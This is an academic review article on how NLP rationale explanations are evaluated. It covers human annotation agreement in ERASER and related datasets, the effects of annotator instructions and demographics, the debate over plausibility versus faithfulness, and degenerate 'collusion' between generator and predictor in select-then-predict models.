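There are sensible reasons for the changes. *Agentic LLM reasoning in pediatric diabetes outcome prediction from multimodal medical records* (2026) describes a system that cites tens of features per patient, so removing them all at once would leave little of the record. Under its definition of sufficiency, the fall of 0.05 in the film example would give a score of 0.95. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) counts label changes instead of probability changes and averages over every possible cut-off. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) deals with generated text, which has no single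 label whose probability could fall. But a sufficiency of 0.9 is very good under the last three definitions and very bad under the original one, so anyone comparing papers has to check the formula first.

Even with the original formula, a raw score is hard to interpret without knowing what random words would score. This is the main criticism of ERASER in *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026), which compares every rationale with 50 random selections of the same size. The criticism is a little unfair to DeYoung and colleagues, who published random baselines for importance scores, though without testing whether the differences could be due to chance.

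## Experiments on annotators: how stable human rationales are

Every agreement score depends on which words the annotators happened to mark. If other annotators would have marked different words, a model could gain or lose points without any change in how it works. DeYoung and colleagues checked this for six of ERASER's seven datasets by comparing annotations of the same texts:

| Dataset | Kappa | Precision | Recall | Texts | Comparison |
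|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 0.854 | 0.931 | 0.855 | 24 | research team with the existing annotation |
| e-SNLI | 0.743 | 0.812 | 0.853 | 9,807 | each of three annotators with their majority |
| MultiRC | 0.728 | 0.695 | 0.910 | 99 | research team with the existing annotation |
| Film reviews | 0.712 | 0.693 | 0.989 | 96 | each of two annotators with their majority |
| CoS-E | 0.619 | 0.626 | 0.792 | 100 | research team with the existing annotation |
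| BoolQ | 0.618 | 0.647 | 0.726 | 199 | each of three annotators with their majority |

DeYoung and colleagues conclude that agreement is substantial or better throughout. Evidence Inference has no agreement figure because only one medical professional marked each article. They expect such experts to agree but didn't test this.

The figures for e-SNLI and BoolQ overstate how well annotators agree with each other, because each annotator was compared with a majority vote that included their own. Suppose two of three annotators mark a word and the third doesn't. One annotator in three disagrees with the majority, but two of the three possible pairs disagree with each other. Comparing annotators with their own majority therefore halves the rate of disagreement. Three people who each marked a random quarter of the words would have a kappa of about 0 with one another but about 0.43 with their majority.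 If the majority marks about as many words as each individual does, the kappa of 0.743 on e-SNLI corresponds to about 0.49 between two annotators, and the 0.618 on BoolQ to about 0.24.

With only two annotators, as on the film reviews, it isn't clear what counts as a majority. The recall of 0.989 suggests that DeYoung and colleagues counted a word only if both people had marked it, since each person's marks would then contain the whole reference. If so, the precision means that each annotator marked about 69 per cent of the words the other chose. Comparing the two directly would then give an F1 of at most about 0.69, lower than the published 0.799.

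The figures for FEVER, MultiRC and CoS-E don't have this problem, although members of the research team are not typical annotators. Chance alone probably doesn't explain FEVER's lead, despite the small number of texts, because kappa has a standard deviation of 0.196 between texts, which gives a standard error of 0.04. FEVER's annotators had an easier job, because they chose among about twelve whole sentences and never had to decide where a phrase begins.

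### Workers and instructions

In *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP*, Chiang and Lee (2022) tested two things that dataset papers often leave out: who the annotators were and exactly what they had to do. In their review of ERASER, they list no dataset with both a description of the annotators' qualifications and detailed instructions.

The researchers chose 100 questions from CoS-E and 100 film-review sentences from SST-2, and kept only clear cases with correct labels. Three Mechanical Turk workers marked each text. They knew the right answer and had to mark at least one word.

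Mechanical Turk records each worker's approval rate, the share of past tasks that employers accepted. In the least restricted group, workers with rates above 80 per cent, about 17 per cent of the CoS-E annotations were empty, although the instructions warned that the researchers would reject these. Among workers with rates above 95 per cent, about 1.7 per cent were empty. But even in this group, some workers marked only the first word, or a random collection of words such as "the" and "is". Some workers with Amazon's "Master" qualification also did consistently poor work. For BoolQ, DeYoung and colleagues required an approval rate above 98 per cent and 10,000 accepted tasks. This should have excluded most people who submit nothing, but not everyone who marks words at random.

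Chiang and Lee therefore hand-picked reliable workers with ten trial tasks before they compared instructions. These are the results for the seven versions on SST-2, where the last two columns show how well two explanation methods agreed with the workers:

| Instruction | Share marked | Gradient | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words that support the sentiment | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| Words critical for predicting it | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
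| Parts that support it | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| Parts critical for predicting it | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Parts that support it, with examples of single words | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.37 |
| Parts that support it, with examples of long spans | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| Words whose removal would lower your confidence | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.47 |

Workers who saw examples of long spans marked more than twice as much text as those told to imagine removing each word. Common words such as "the" and "of" made up 28 per cent of the first group's selections and 10 per cent of the second's. Workers agreed with each other most under the removal instruction, and seeing examples did not increase agreement.

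Gradient scores words by their gradients, and Integrated Gradients adds these up as the input changes gradually from a blank text to the real one. Integrated Gradients scores higher than Gradient under the removal instruction (0.47 to 0.42) but lower when workers have seen long spans (0.34 to 0.41). Two researchers using the same sentences and classifier could therefore rank the methods in opposite orders because they had asked annotators different questions.

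The reversal may have more to do with how much people mark than with which words they mark. Chiang and Lee had each method select as many words as the workers marked on average, so longer annotations test more of a method's ranking. The score for Integrated Gradients falls almost steadily as the marked share rises, whatever the wording, while the score for Gradient hardly changes. Perhaps Integrated Gradients is good at finding the few most important words and poor at ranking the rest.

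Another of their methods, occlusion, hides each word in turn and measures the change in the classifier's output. Workers had to imagine something similar under the removal instruction, but occlusion's agreement with them was only 0.34. However, the workers were judging their own confidence rather than the classifier's.

These are small differences from 100 sentences, and Chiang and Lee don't report margins of error. For each sentence they kept the highest of the three workers' kappas, which raises all the scores. On CoS-E the ranking did not reverse. Gradient scored between 0.55 and 0.61 under every instruction, and Integrated Gradients between 0.29 and 0.36. Workers also agreed with each other more on CoS-E than on SST-2, even when the instructions were vague. The classifier was right on only 48.5 per cent of the CoS-E questions, and Chiang and Lee suggest that this may be why the methods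 behaved differently there. The experiment is good evidence that instructions change annotations, but weaker evidence about how often they would change the ranking of methods.

### Annotators of different ages and ethnicities

Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard (2023), in *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?*, asked whether people from different backgrounds mark different words. They recruited annotators through Prolific, a website for finding research participants. After exclusions, they had 744 people in six groups, divided by age (under 36 or over 37) and by whether they identified as Black, Latino or White. Each person chose labels for about ten texts and marked the words that supported each label. Most rationale datasets instead give annotators the correct label.

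The texts were 500 questions from CoS-E, 263 sentences from SST-2 and 480 from DynaSent, a dataset of product and service reviews. One person from each group annotated each text. Jakobsen and colleagues compared rationales only where all six annotators had chosen the same label, which left 161, 152 and 209 texts. Annotators who agree on a label can still mark different words. For example, everyone might choose the bus depot when asked where you would find people standing in a line outside, but one person might mark "people standing" and another "a line outside".

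White annotators' rationales were on average more similar to those of the other groups, while young Black annotators agreed least with others on the two sentiment datasets. On SST-2, young Black annotators marked an unusually small share of the text, which would lower their scores. On DynaSent they marked about as much as everyone else, so their lower agreement there must come from which words they chose. Each text had only one annotator per group, so the study can't show whether two young Black annotators would agree with each other more than with anyone else. This makes it hard to tell group differences from individual ones.

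Jakobsen and colleagues also computed importance scores for 16 language models and compared them with each group's marks. On the sentiment data, the models' scores matched the marks of older annotators better than those of younger annotators of the same ethnicity, except among White annotators on SST-2. Larger models generally predicted better, but their scores matched human marks less well in most of the tests. Jakobsen and colleagues conclude that the models are biased towards older and White annotators.

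A simpler possible explanation for the age difference is that older annotators marked more words. Each model selected the same share of words as the group had marked on average. If a group marks a share S and a program selects the same share at random, the expected F1 is about S, so groups that mark more get higher scores even from random selections. Older annotators marked more than younger ones in every comparison except the one between White annotators on SST-2, and the models' scores followed the same pattern. Among Black annotators on SST-2, the older group marked 32.1 per cent of the words and the younger group 25.1 per cent, which would raise the expected F1 of a random selection by about 0.07. That is more than the average gap between a model's best and worst group, which was 0.054. The models' average F1 was 0.29, which is also about what random words would score.

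### Keeping every annotator's marks

Most researchers combine several annotations into one reference by majority vote, but this rule is ambiguous when there are two annotators. In *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, a word counts if at least half of the annotators who supplied a rationale marked it, so one of two is enough. In the film reviews, both annotators apparently have to mark it.

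Muscato and colleagues compared several alternatives to the majority vote on hate speech, where people often disagree. They used HateXplain, which has three annotators per post, and HateBRXplain, a set of Brazilian Instagram comments that two experts annotated. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but works for any number of annotators. For rationales, alpha was 0.49 on HateXplain and 0.62 on HateBRXplain.

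In one post that attacks supporters of immigration, the three annotators marked six, eight and five words. At least two marked "illegal", "immigration", "islamic", "liberal", "progressives" and "globalists", so these six words form the majority reference. The union, which keeps any word that someone marked, adds "culture", "refugees" and "idiot". A soft reference scores each word by the share of annotators who marked it, so "immigration" gets 1, "liberal" 0.67 and "refugees" 0.33.

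A model that Muscato and colleagues trained on majority references selected the six majority words, and one trained on soft references selected all nine. These are their F1 scores against three possible references, calculated from the published word lists:

| Reference | Six-word selection | Nine-word selection |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Union | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Second annotator alone | 0.71 | 0.94 |

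Muscato and colleagues take this example as a sign that soft references capture more of the diversity in human rationales. The model trained on them also labelled the post offensive, as the second annotator did, while the other two called it hate speech, so the model may just have matched one person's view.

The results are mixed. On HateXplain, the best soft version of a model with supervised attention had a token F1 of 0.681 and an AUPRC of 0.798, compared with 0.651 and 0.753 for the majority version. On HateBRXplain, the majority version scored higher on both, with 0.745 and 0.831 compared with 0.655 and 0.814. Muscato and colleagues conclude that softer references generally work better. Perhaps they help more on HateXplain because its annotators disagree more, so a majority vote discards more information. But two datasets and one random seed aren't enough to show that. The significance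 tests don't show it either, because they compare the hard measures with the soft ones, not models trained on different references.

People also disagree when asked directly whether a rationale is convincing. Muscato and colleagues had five people rate the nine-word model's selections on 40 other posts. For a sexist post about girls joining the Boy Scouts, the ratings ranged from 1 to 4 on a five-point scale.

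### Careless work, unclear instructions and equally good rationales

Low agreement can have different causes, and a remedy for one can make another worse. A soft reference works well when three thoughtful annotators noticed different things, but if one of the three marked words at random, it still gives those words a weight of 0.33.

Researchers can address careless work by screening annotators and discarding bad annotations before combining the rest. They can also give annotators a reason to be careful. In *PALRACE* (2021), a reading-comprehension dataset, 179 students marked at most five words per passage as relevant to a question. At least a week later, they had to answer questions with only the marked words visible, and they received a bonus for correct answers, which would have been much harder to earn with random marks.

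Giving annotators the same text twice also helps, because people who disagree with their own earlier marks can't be expected to agree with anyone else's. *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification* (2024) describes a study that repeated texts after several weeks, though only three of them. The researchers first tried online workers, but many struggled with the set-up, so they personally instructed two students and one member of their own team instead.

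If careful annotators agree more after the instructions are reworded, as Chiang and Lee's hand-picked workers did on SST-2, unclear instructions are a more likely cause of the disagreement. The remedy is then to define precisely what counts as evidence and publish the definition. Adding annotators would only give a better average of different interpretations of the task. Precise instructions still don't guarantee the right reference, since the labels on the beer reviews are highly reliable but record only topics.

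The annotation procedure matters as much as the wording of the instructions. *Learning to Explain* (2026) reports an alpha of 0.84 on SST-2, where Chiang and Lee found low agreement under most instructions, but its two annotators were checking rationales that a language model had already written. The paper attributes the high agreement to obvious sentiment words such as "excellent". Agreeing on a proposed selection is also easier than producing the same one independently.

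Some disagreement would remain even with careful annotators and perfect instructions, because a text can contain several good reasons for the same label. Agreement on labels is therefore a poor guide to agreement on rationales. In one example from *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023), every annotator agreed that one sentence followed from another, yet the alpha for the words they highlighted was only 0.08. In another, the labels split almost evenly between the three options, while the alpha for the highlights was 0.43.

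An experiment in *LiTEx* (2025) suggests that the words people highlight depend largely on the reason they have in mind. Two annotators received 201 sentence pairs from e-SNLI, each with its label and a written explanation, and highlighted the words that supported the explanation. Their highlights agreed closely, with an IoU of 0.889. Each annotator's overlap with the original e-SNLI highlights was lower, at 0.659 and 0.712. LiTEx attributes this to some subjectivity in how people choose words even when they agree on the explanation, but the original annotators also worked under different instructions.

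When several rationales are equally good, it is better to keep them separate than to merge them. Suppose a review praises a film in three places and each of three annotators marks a different one. A majority vote would leave an empty reference, although all three rationales are valid. The union contains all the evidence, but a model that selects one phrase would have a recall of only about a third. If researchers instead score the model against each annotator and keep the best match, as R4C does with its three derivations, any of the three phrases gets a perfect score. This would also suit HotpotQA questions with redundant evidence. Best-match scoring is fairer when a rationale only has to justify the label, but the union is better when it should contain all the evidence.

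Researchers can check whether annotators' different selections are equally good by showing each one to someone else and asking for the label. If readers reach the right label from each selection alone, the disagreement is not a mistake. Individual cases can still be hard to classify. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) describes an annotator who judged the same claim against a text and against a picture. Both times the explanation depended on whether the scene could be placed in Colorado, but the label changed from neutral to contradiction. This could be an error or a personal view of where the boundary between the two labels lies.

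Keeping rationales separate also requires data that researchers rarely collect. *Fine-Grained Perspectives* (2026), which trains a model to predict each annotator's own labels and explanations, notes that few datasets contain both disagreement and distinct rationales. If a dataset keeps only the combined reference, nobody can later tell whether an unmarked word was irrelevant or was a good reason for one annotator's label.

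## The argument over whether agreement can measure interpretability

Better annotation would make agreement scores more reliable, but they would still only measure how well a model's selections match people's. Jacovi and Goldberg argued in 2020 that such a comparison can't show whether a rationale is faithful. Their objection comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. A human rationale records which text people regard as support for the correct label.
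2. A rationale is faithful if it accurately shows what led the model to its output.
3. A model can reach an output, even a correct one, by a route that people wouldn't take.
4. Agreement with human rationales therefore can't establish, by itself, that a rationale is faithful.

A model can reach the right answer by a different route from the annotators', such as one of HotpotQA's shortcuts. Annotators also work without seeing the model, so they mark the same words whichever model researchers later score. Showing them the model wouldn't help much because, as Jacovi and Goldberg point out, people who understood it well enough to judge an explanation wouldn't need one.

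The problem is clearest when the model is wrong. Suppose people marked the praise in a positive film review, and a classifier calls the review negative because of a complaint about the ticket price. A faithful rationale would show the complaint and have an F1 of 0, while a rationale that consisted of the praise would have an F1 of 1.0 even though the praise supports the opposite label. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of faithfulness should not use human judgements of the explanation or correct answers supplied by people.

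Human rationales may not record how the annotators reached the label. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) cites psychological research in which people gave convincing reasons for choices whose outcomes the experimenters had secretly manipulated. An annotator's marks can therefore justify a label well without accurately describing how the annotator or a model reached it.

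### One classifier, two explanations

Agreement with human annotations can give a low score to an accurate explanation of a prediction and a high score to an inaccurate one. Suppose a classifier labels a film review negative because the review names an actor whose films mostly had bad reviews in the training data. Human annotators marked the words "dull and far too long". One program correctly identifies the actor's name as what the classifier relied on, and its F1 is 0. A second program, a separate network trained on human rationales and with no connection to the classifier, selects "dull and far too long", so its F1 is 1.0. The second program would still score 1.0 if the classifier were replaced with one that chose labels at random.

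A convincing but unfaithful explanation can do harm. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who sees a model's prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to be the model's reasoning. If the model relied on the defendant's neighbourhood and the explanation showed only earlier convictions, the judge would have no reason to object.

*A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) goes further and claims that measures based on plausibility provide no useful information about a model's inner mechanism, which is too strong. Suppose a model's rationales are as likely to be faithful as not. If faithful rationales match people's 80 per cent of the time and unfaithful ones 20 per cent, a match raises the probability of faithfulness from 50 to 80 per cent. But if the model learned to imitate annotators, its rationales might match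 80 per cent of the time whether or not they are faithful, and the probability stays at 50 per cent. Agreement is therefore some evidence of faithfulness for a model that never saw human rationales and had no easy shortcut, and almost none for a model trained on them.

Many researchers accept in principle the distinction between plausibility and correctness. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a systematic review, lists several papers that warn against confusing the two. Muscato and colleagues, for example, report removal tests separately from agreement.

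Those other tests have problems too. According to Jacovi and Goldberg, existing tests depend on at least one of three assumptions: that models with the same predictions reason in the same way, that a model reasons similarly when it makes similar decisions about similar inputs, or that different parts of the input contribute independently. ERASER's comprehensiveness and sufficiency depend on the third, which is doubtful for neural networks because words interact, as when "not" changes the effect of "disappointed". They also expect no method to be perfectly faithful, since any explanation simplifies the model, and recommend measuring degrees of faithfulness. Agreement with human annotations still can't replace these tests, because it doesn't measure how the model reasons.

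### The guarantee of exclusion

Some argue that select-then-predict models need no test of faithfulness, because the predictor never receives the unselected words. *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* (2021) presents this guarantee as the advantage of such models over attention weights. If the design ensures faithfulness, we only need to test whether the selected words make sense to people, and agreement is a reasonable way to measure that.

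*Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (Jain, Pinter and colleagues, 2020) is unusually clear about what its guarantee of faithfulness covers. In its system, FRESH, one network learns to classify full texts, and its attention weights or gradients determine which words to extract. A separate classifier then learns from the extracted words alone. The attention weights or gradients need not be faithful to the first network, because the guarantee covers only the second. A user can be certain which words the final classifier received, but not why the system chose them.

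This gap matters because the choice can carry the label. Zheng, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models*, construct an example from three parts:

1. An ordinary classifier reads the whole review and decides whether it is positive.
2. A generator selects the first word if the decision was positive and the first two words if it was negative.
3. A predictor learns that one word means positive and two mean negative.

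For a review that begins "The plot makes no sense", the rationale would be "The plot". The guarantee holds because the predictor has read only those two words. The system is as accurate as the ordinary classifier, but readers learn nothing about the decision from the rationale.

This system would have low agreement, because annotators would rarely mark "The plot". Zheng and colleagues therefore change the generator so that it selects the three most positive or most negative words, depending on the decision already made. The rationale might now be "dull", "clumsy" and "worst", which annotators could well have marked too, even though the decision might still have depended on an actor's name. A single network could learn to imitate the hidden classifier and the generator together, so the finished model's design would not reveal that there had been an earlier decision. The model would satisfy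 the guarantee and have high agreement, but its rationale would still hide the reason for the prediction.

*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) describes how a model trained on human rationales could learn to select words other than the ones it relies on. In its invented example, a review reads "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short," and "Iran" is a stronger sign of a negative label in the training data than "disappointed", which also occurs in phrases like "not disappointed". The generator has learned from human rationales, in which people would avoid giving the country as a reason, so it bases its negative prediction on "Iran" but selects "disappointed". Changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" would make the prediction positive.

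Some made-up numbers show why the predictor learns to rely on the selected word. Suppose "disappointed" appears in 1,000 reviews, of which 600 are negative. The word alone is a weak clue, but the generator selects it in only 200 of these reviews, after the country's name has already pointed to a negative label, and 180 of the 200 are negative. When the predictor receives "disappointed", the chance of a negative label is therefore 90 per cent instead of 60. The full stop that Liu and colleagues found can become informative in the same way. Agreement would expose that case, but it can't detect this one because annotators would have marked "disappointed" too.

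Jacovi and Goldberg also tested whether the positions of the selected words are informative. They trained a network to predict a model's output from the pattern of selected and unselected positions, without the words. For a Lei-style model, the network's accuracy was 69.1 per cent on IMDB film reviews, where chance is 50 per cent, and 41.4 per cent on news articles with four possible topics, where chance is 25 per cent. On Evidence Inference it did no better than chance. For FRESH, accuracy on the film reviews was lower, at 54.2 per cent.

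As Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge, these results don't prove that the predictors use the pattern. The pattern could have a harmless cause. If reviewers justify negative verdicts at greater length, for example, a selection that simply captures the justification would also be longer for a negative review. The chance figures also assume that the model predicts every class equally often.

The guarantee also doesn't reveal how the predictor reasons. If a model selects 20 per cent of a 145-word beer review, we know that the predictor didn't read the other 116 words, but not which of the 29 selected words mattered or how it combined them. Zheng and colleagues compare a rationale with the list of numbers that an image classifier computes just before its final step. The final step uses only those numbers, yet researchers rarely treat them as an explanation, because they don't understand how the network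 produced them. A rationale is easier to read than those numbers, but reading it doesn't explain how the generator chose the words.

The guarantee is still useful because it is a precise claim about the predictor. But it doesn't cover the whole model, so it can't justify treating agreement as the only thing left to measure.

### Explaining the data instead of the model

Liu and colleagues avoid much of the objection by describing the purpose of select-then-predict training as "data-centric". They mean that it should explain the connection between a text and its label, whichever model someone later uses. A rationale can then be faithful to the predictor but not to the dataset, like the full stop in the beer review.

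If this is the aim, agreement is the right kind of measure. A human rationale is a claim about which text supports a label, so it makes sense to compare an extracted rationale with it, even though neither describes a model's reasoning. Accuracy is a poor alternative because a predictor can learn to classify its training texts from almost meaningless selections, as Liu and colleagues note. Extracted rationales also have practical uses. Liu and colleagues suggest fine-tuning language models on them instead of the full texts, which might keep the models from learning biases in the rest.

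However, the annotations have to suit this purpose, and the beer annotations record topics instead of reasons. Lei and colleagues had already warned in 2016 that it may be unclear what counts as a rationale, which makes the task hard to evaluate.

Whether agreement is a suitable measure also depends on which connection between text and label one wants to explain. In Dai and Goebel's radiology example, the hospital's name is part of the statistical pattern in the data. Someone looking for flaws in the dataset would want a method to select the name, but selecting it would lower the method's agreement with the human annotations. Liu and colleagues avoid this conflict by using the filtered beer reviews, which they treat as free of misleading patterns, and by assuming that each text contains a real rationale on which its label is based. Under those assumptions, agreement can show that a method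 finds good reasons for labels but not that a particular classifier is interpretable, although papers on these methods, including theirs, often present interpretability as the motivation.

### What readers take a highlight to mean

Readers usually take a highlighted passage as a reason for the prediction, not just as the predictor's input. Jacovi and Goldberg connect this with a 1944 experiment in which people attributed emotions and intentions to moving shapes. They argue that faithfulness is therefore not enough, because a rationale should also mean what its readers will take it to mean. The two-word rationale "The plot" fails this test even though the predictor used it.

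Researchers disagree about whether a model's rationales should resemble the ones people give. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate explanations, keeps plausibility as a goal partly because it makes explanations easier to interpret and more likely to be accepted. Jacovi and Goldberg reject this view in a section titled "Plausibility is not the Answer", arguing that people who ask for an explanation want to understand the decision, not to be persuaded that it was correct. An otherwise innocent error becomes something like a lie if the model made it for a bad reason but shows a good one.

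On their account, the reader's idea of how the words were chosen has to match how the model chose them. They say readers commonly take a highlight either as a summary, which contains everything important and was made before any decision, or as evidence, which someone collected to support a decision already made. In ordinary select-then-predict models, the generator learns from the labels, so it can work out the label before it selects the words, and a reader can't safely assume either idea is right.

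Their example is a long, mixed review of a plastic book holder. One imaginary model selects only the word "nice", and another selects passages that sum up the review. Both predict a positive rating. If a customer claims that the product's sturdiness played no part in the decision, the first model's selection can't be used to check the claim, since the generator may have used information about sturdiness to choose "nice". Yet the first model would have perfect precision if annotators had marked "nice".

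Jacovi and Goldberg propose that the model instead make a prediction from the full text first, then select a passage, and finally check that the passage alone leads to the same prediction. The passage then serves as evidence for an earlier decision and is not presented as complete. This order also avoids the loss of accuracy that often comes with selecting the passage first. In the results they collected, Lei-style models made 22 per cent more errors on IMDB and 38 per cent more on the beer reviews than comparable models that used the full text.

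They demonstrate the approach with a news story about a software flaw in Siemens phones that could hurt the company's profits. A classifier wrongly labelled the story as science and technology instead of business. It chose business when given the body of the story without the headline. Adding "Siemens", "Cell" or "Users" from the headline was enough to change the label back to science and technology. Someone fixing the classifier could learn a lot from this result, which was found without a human rationale.

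Zheng and colleagues disagree with the new order. They want the model to select words before it predicts, using a generator that people can understand, and they object that a classifier may behave arbitrarily on text with words missing. Jacovi and Goldberg include randomly shortened texts in training, which reduces this risk but may not remove it. The check is also easy to pass, since "nice" alone would probably lead to a positive prediction. Both sides are arguing about how the model selects words, which agreement with human annotations doesn't measure.

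### When low agreement exposes a shortcut

Agreement is more useful as a warning. If annotators know the correct rule for a task and a model relies on something else, its rationale should contain words they didn't mark. For example, a cancer classifier might select the hospital's name. Jacovi and Goldberg list debugging among the uses of highlights, because a developer can see whether a model made an error by focusing on the wrong text or by misjudging the right text. This is compatible with their objection, since the developer establishes what the model relied on before using human knowledge to judge the model.

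The inference from low agreement to a shortcut holds only under certain conditions:

- **The rationale is faithful.** Otherwise the fault may lie with the explanation method, and the model may be fine.
- **People know the correct rule, and it is the only good one.** A model might detect a real sign of disease that doctors haven't noticed.
- **The annotation is exhaustive.** Otherwise the model may have found good evidence that annotators left unmarked.
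- **The score reflects which words the model selected, not how many.** Precision is the better measure here, because a model that uses only part of the marked evidence has low recall without relying on a shortcut. Even precision must fall if the model has to select more words than people marked.

Poor training can also lower agreement. *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* gives an example with two sentences, the first of which is the better evidence. The generator happens to start by selecting the second, so the predictor learns to use only that one. The loss is then 2, whereas it would be 1 if both networks used the first sentence. But if the generator alone switched, the loss would rise to 10, because the predictor hasn't learned to use the first sentence. The generator therefore keeps selecting the second sentence, which is worse evidence but may still be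 a legitimate reason for the label.

When the conditions hold, one can test the suspicion that the model relies on the hospital's name by replacing the name in the text. If the diagnosis changes, the model relies on the name.

High agreement isn't similarly reassuring. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) reports that a Lei-style model trained on beer appearance tended to select colour words such as "yellow". It treats this as a sign of degeneration, since most of these reviews begin by describing the colour. Those words would count as correct when scored against the beer annotations.

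### Matching the measure to the purpose

DeYoung and colleagues wrote that the quality of a rationale depends on its intended use. The same is true of agreement as a measure. Someone auditing a model needs to know what it relied on, but someone reading a long medical article may only need the sentences that answer a question, however a program found them. For that reader, a separate extractor trained on human rationales would be a good tool, as long as nobody presents its output as another model's reasoning.

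Highlights that help users aren't necessarily faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its prediction is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions because they would put more trust in predictions with sensible-looking highlights, but the highlights would have nothing to do with how the system reached its predictions.

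Training with rationales has another aim, usually to make a model predict better. Kamp and colleagues note that the question is then whether human rationales contain enough information for a model to learn from. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* trains a model to direct its attention to the words that annotators marked, then uses the words with the most attention as the model's explanation. Agreement can show that this training worked as intended, but not that the predictions depend on those words.

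| Purpose | Is agreement an appropriate measure? | What else to check |
|---|---|---|
| Auditing a model | Not as a test of faithfulness. Low precision can point to a shortcut once other tests support the rationale's faithfulness | Whether the prediction changes when someone edits the selected text or the rest |
| Finding evidence for a reader | Yes, if annotators marked actual evidence, and all of it | Whether readers can reach the right answer from the selection |
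| Training with rationales | Only to check that the model has learned to select what annotators mark | Accuracy on new texts, and faithfulness if the selections will serve as explanations |

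## Experiments on models: agreement against actual reliance

Researchers can test what a model relied on by changing its input or its training and observing what happens to its predictions. An annotator's marks can't show this. Some of these experiments study degeneration, a failure in which a generator and a predictor come to use meaningless text, such as a full stop, as a signal for the label.

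### How a generator and a predictor can collude

*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* gives the simplest example. The generator selects the first word of the text when the label is 0 and the last word when it is 1. The predictor then only has to learn which end of the text the word comes from. Its predictions are perfect and the rationale is only one word long, but a reader learns nothing from it. In a variant from *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization* (2019), the generator selects a comma for one label and a full stop for the other.

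Such a code can emerge in training without anyone programming it. The generator reads the whole text, so it may be able to work out the label, and training rewards both networks for correct predictions whatever the selected words mean. Selecting a full stop that reliably accompanies positive reviews therefore earns the same reward as selecting a phrase of praise.

This kind of code can be detected because it leaves the real evidence among the unselected words. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* describes a second predictor that learns to predict the label from the unselected words alone. If it does well, the rationale has missed important evidence. The table shows the accuracy of both predictors, in per cent, on beer reviews reduced to their sentences about appearance. The models selected eight words on average, and a classifier given all the words was 87.1 per cent accurate.

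| Generator | Accuracy from selected words | Accuracy from unselected words |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 74.3 | 83.1 |
| Lei model | 81.4 | 74.6 |
| Predicts the label first | 87.0 | 85.8 |
| Predicts the label first, trained against the second predictor | 85.3 | 73.6 |

The generator in the third row classifies the whole text and then selects words to fit its prediction. The selected words give almost the same accuracy as the full text, but the unselected words are nearly as informative, and more informative than the words left over from a random selection. The generator evidently left most of the evidence unselected and conveyed its prediction in some other way. In the last row, training also rewards the generator when the second predictor does badly, which pushes the generator to include real evidence.

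On full reviews, agreement with the human annotations shows the same problem. When the models selected 10 per cent of the text, the label-first generator had a precision of 68.4 per cent, compared with 86.1 for the Lei model and 85.7 for the version trained against the second predictor. It also had the highest accuracy of the three, so ranking the models by accuracy alone would have put the one with the worst rationales first. Even 68.4 per cent may overstate the quality of its rationales, because the beer annotations mark text by topic, so a comma inside a sentence about appearance counts as correct.

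### Random fragments of beer reviews

Liu and colleagues tried to show where such codes come from. Using reviews labelled for aroma, they removed the generator's reward for accurate predictions and trained it only to select about 10 per cent of each text, or about 14 words in an average review. The selected words are unlikely to include much evidence. They then trained a predictor on these fragments, and it was about 95 per cent accurate on the training reviews, close to a predictor trained on full texts.

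Liu and colleagues tested whether the fragments contained enough evidence by giving them to the predictor trained on full texts. It was right only about 58 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They conclude that the fragments contain very little sentiment and that the other predictor had learned to treat meaningless patterns as signs of the label.

They attribute the correlation to selection itself. Full stops are about equally common in positive and negative reviews, but the predictor learns only from what the generator selects. If the generator happens to select full stops more often from positive reviews, the predictor learns to treat them as a positive sign. The generator then gets more reward for selecting them from positive reviews, which strengthens the link.

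This loop is plausible, but the 95 per cent in the experiment with random fragments is weaker evidence for it than it looks. The predictor trained on fragments did much worse on validation reviews, which Liu and colleagues attribute to simple patterns being easy to overfit. But if the generator's selection had linked certain words to certain labels in general, the link should also hold in the validation reviews, because the same generator selects from both. Memorisation would explain both results. Few of the 30,338 training reviews would yield exactly the same 14 words, and a network that sees the fragments often enough can learn the label of each one individually.

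The 58 per cent may also understate how much evidence the fragments contain, because the predictor was trained on full reviews, not fragments. In *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, a classifier trained on a random 10 per cent of each review predicted the appearance rating correctly 65.7 per cent of the time, rising to 72.3 per cent with a random 20 per cent. The aspect and the networks were different, but these figures suggest that random fragments contain some evidence, though far too little to reach 95 per cent.

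The experiment does show that high training accuracy is no evidence that the selected words support the label. It also shows how a code could start, since the generator gets its feedback from a predictor that may already have overfitted to meaningless fragments. The colour words in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* fit this account. The model that favoured them was only 76.4 per cent accurate, while a classifier that read the full text reached 82.3 per cent on development data.

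### The attack test

In their other test, Liu and colleagues examined normally trained models using the attacker from A2I, which selects words that make the predictor output the wrong label. When they trained this attacker alongside the basic model without letting it influence the model, the attack succeeded on a very high proportion of beer reviews for all three aspects. When they also trained the predictor to treat the attacker's selections as noise, the success rate fell to about 50 per cent, roughly what random predictions would give.

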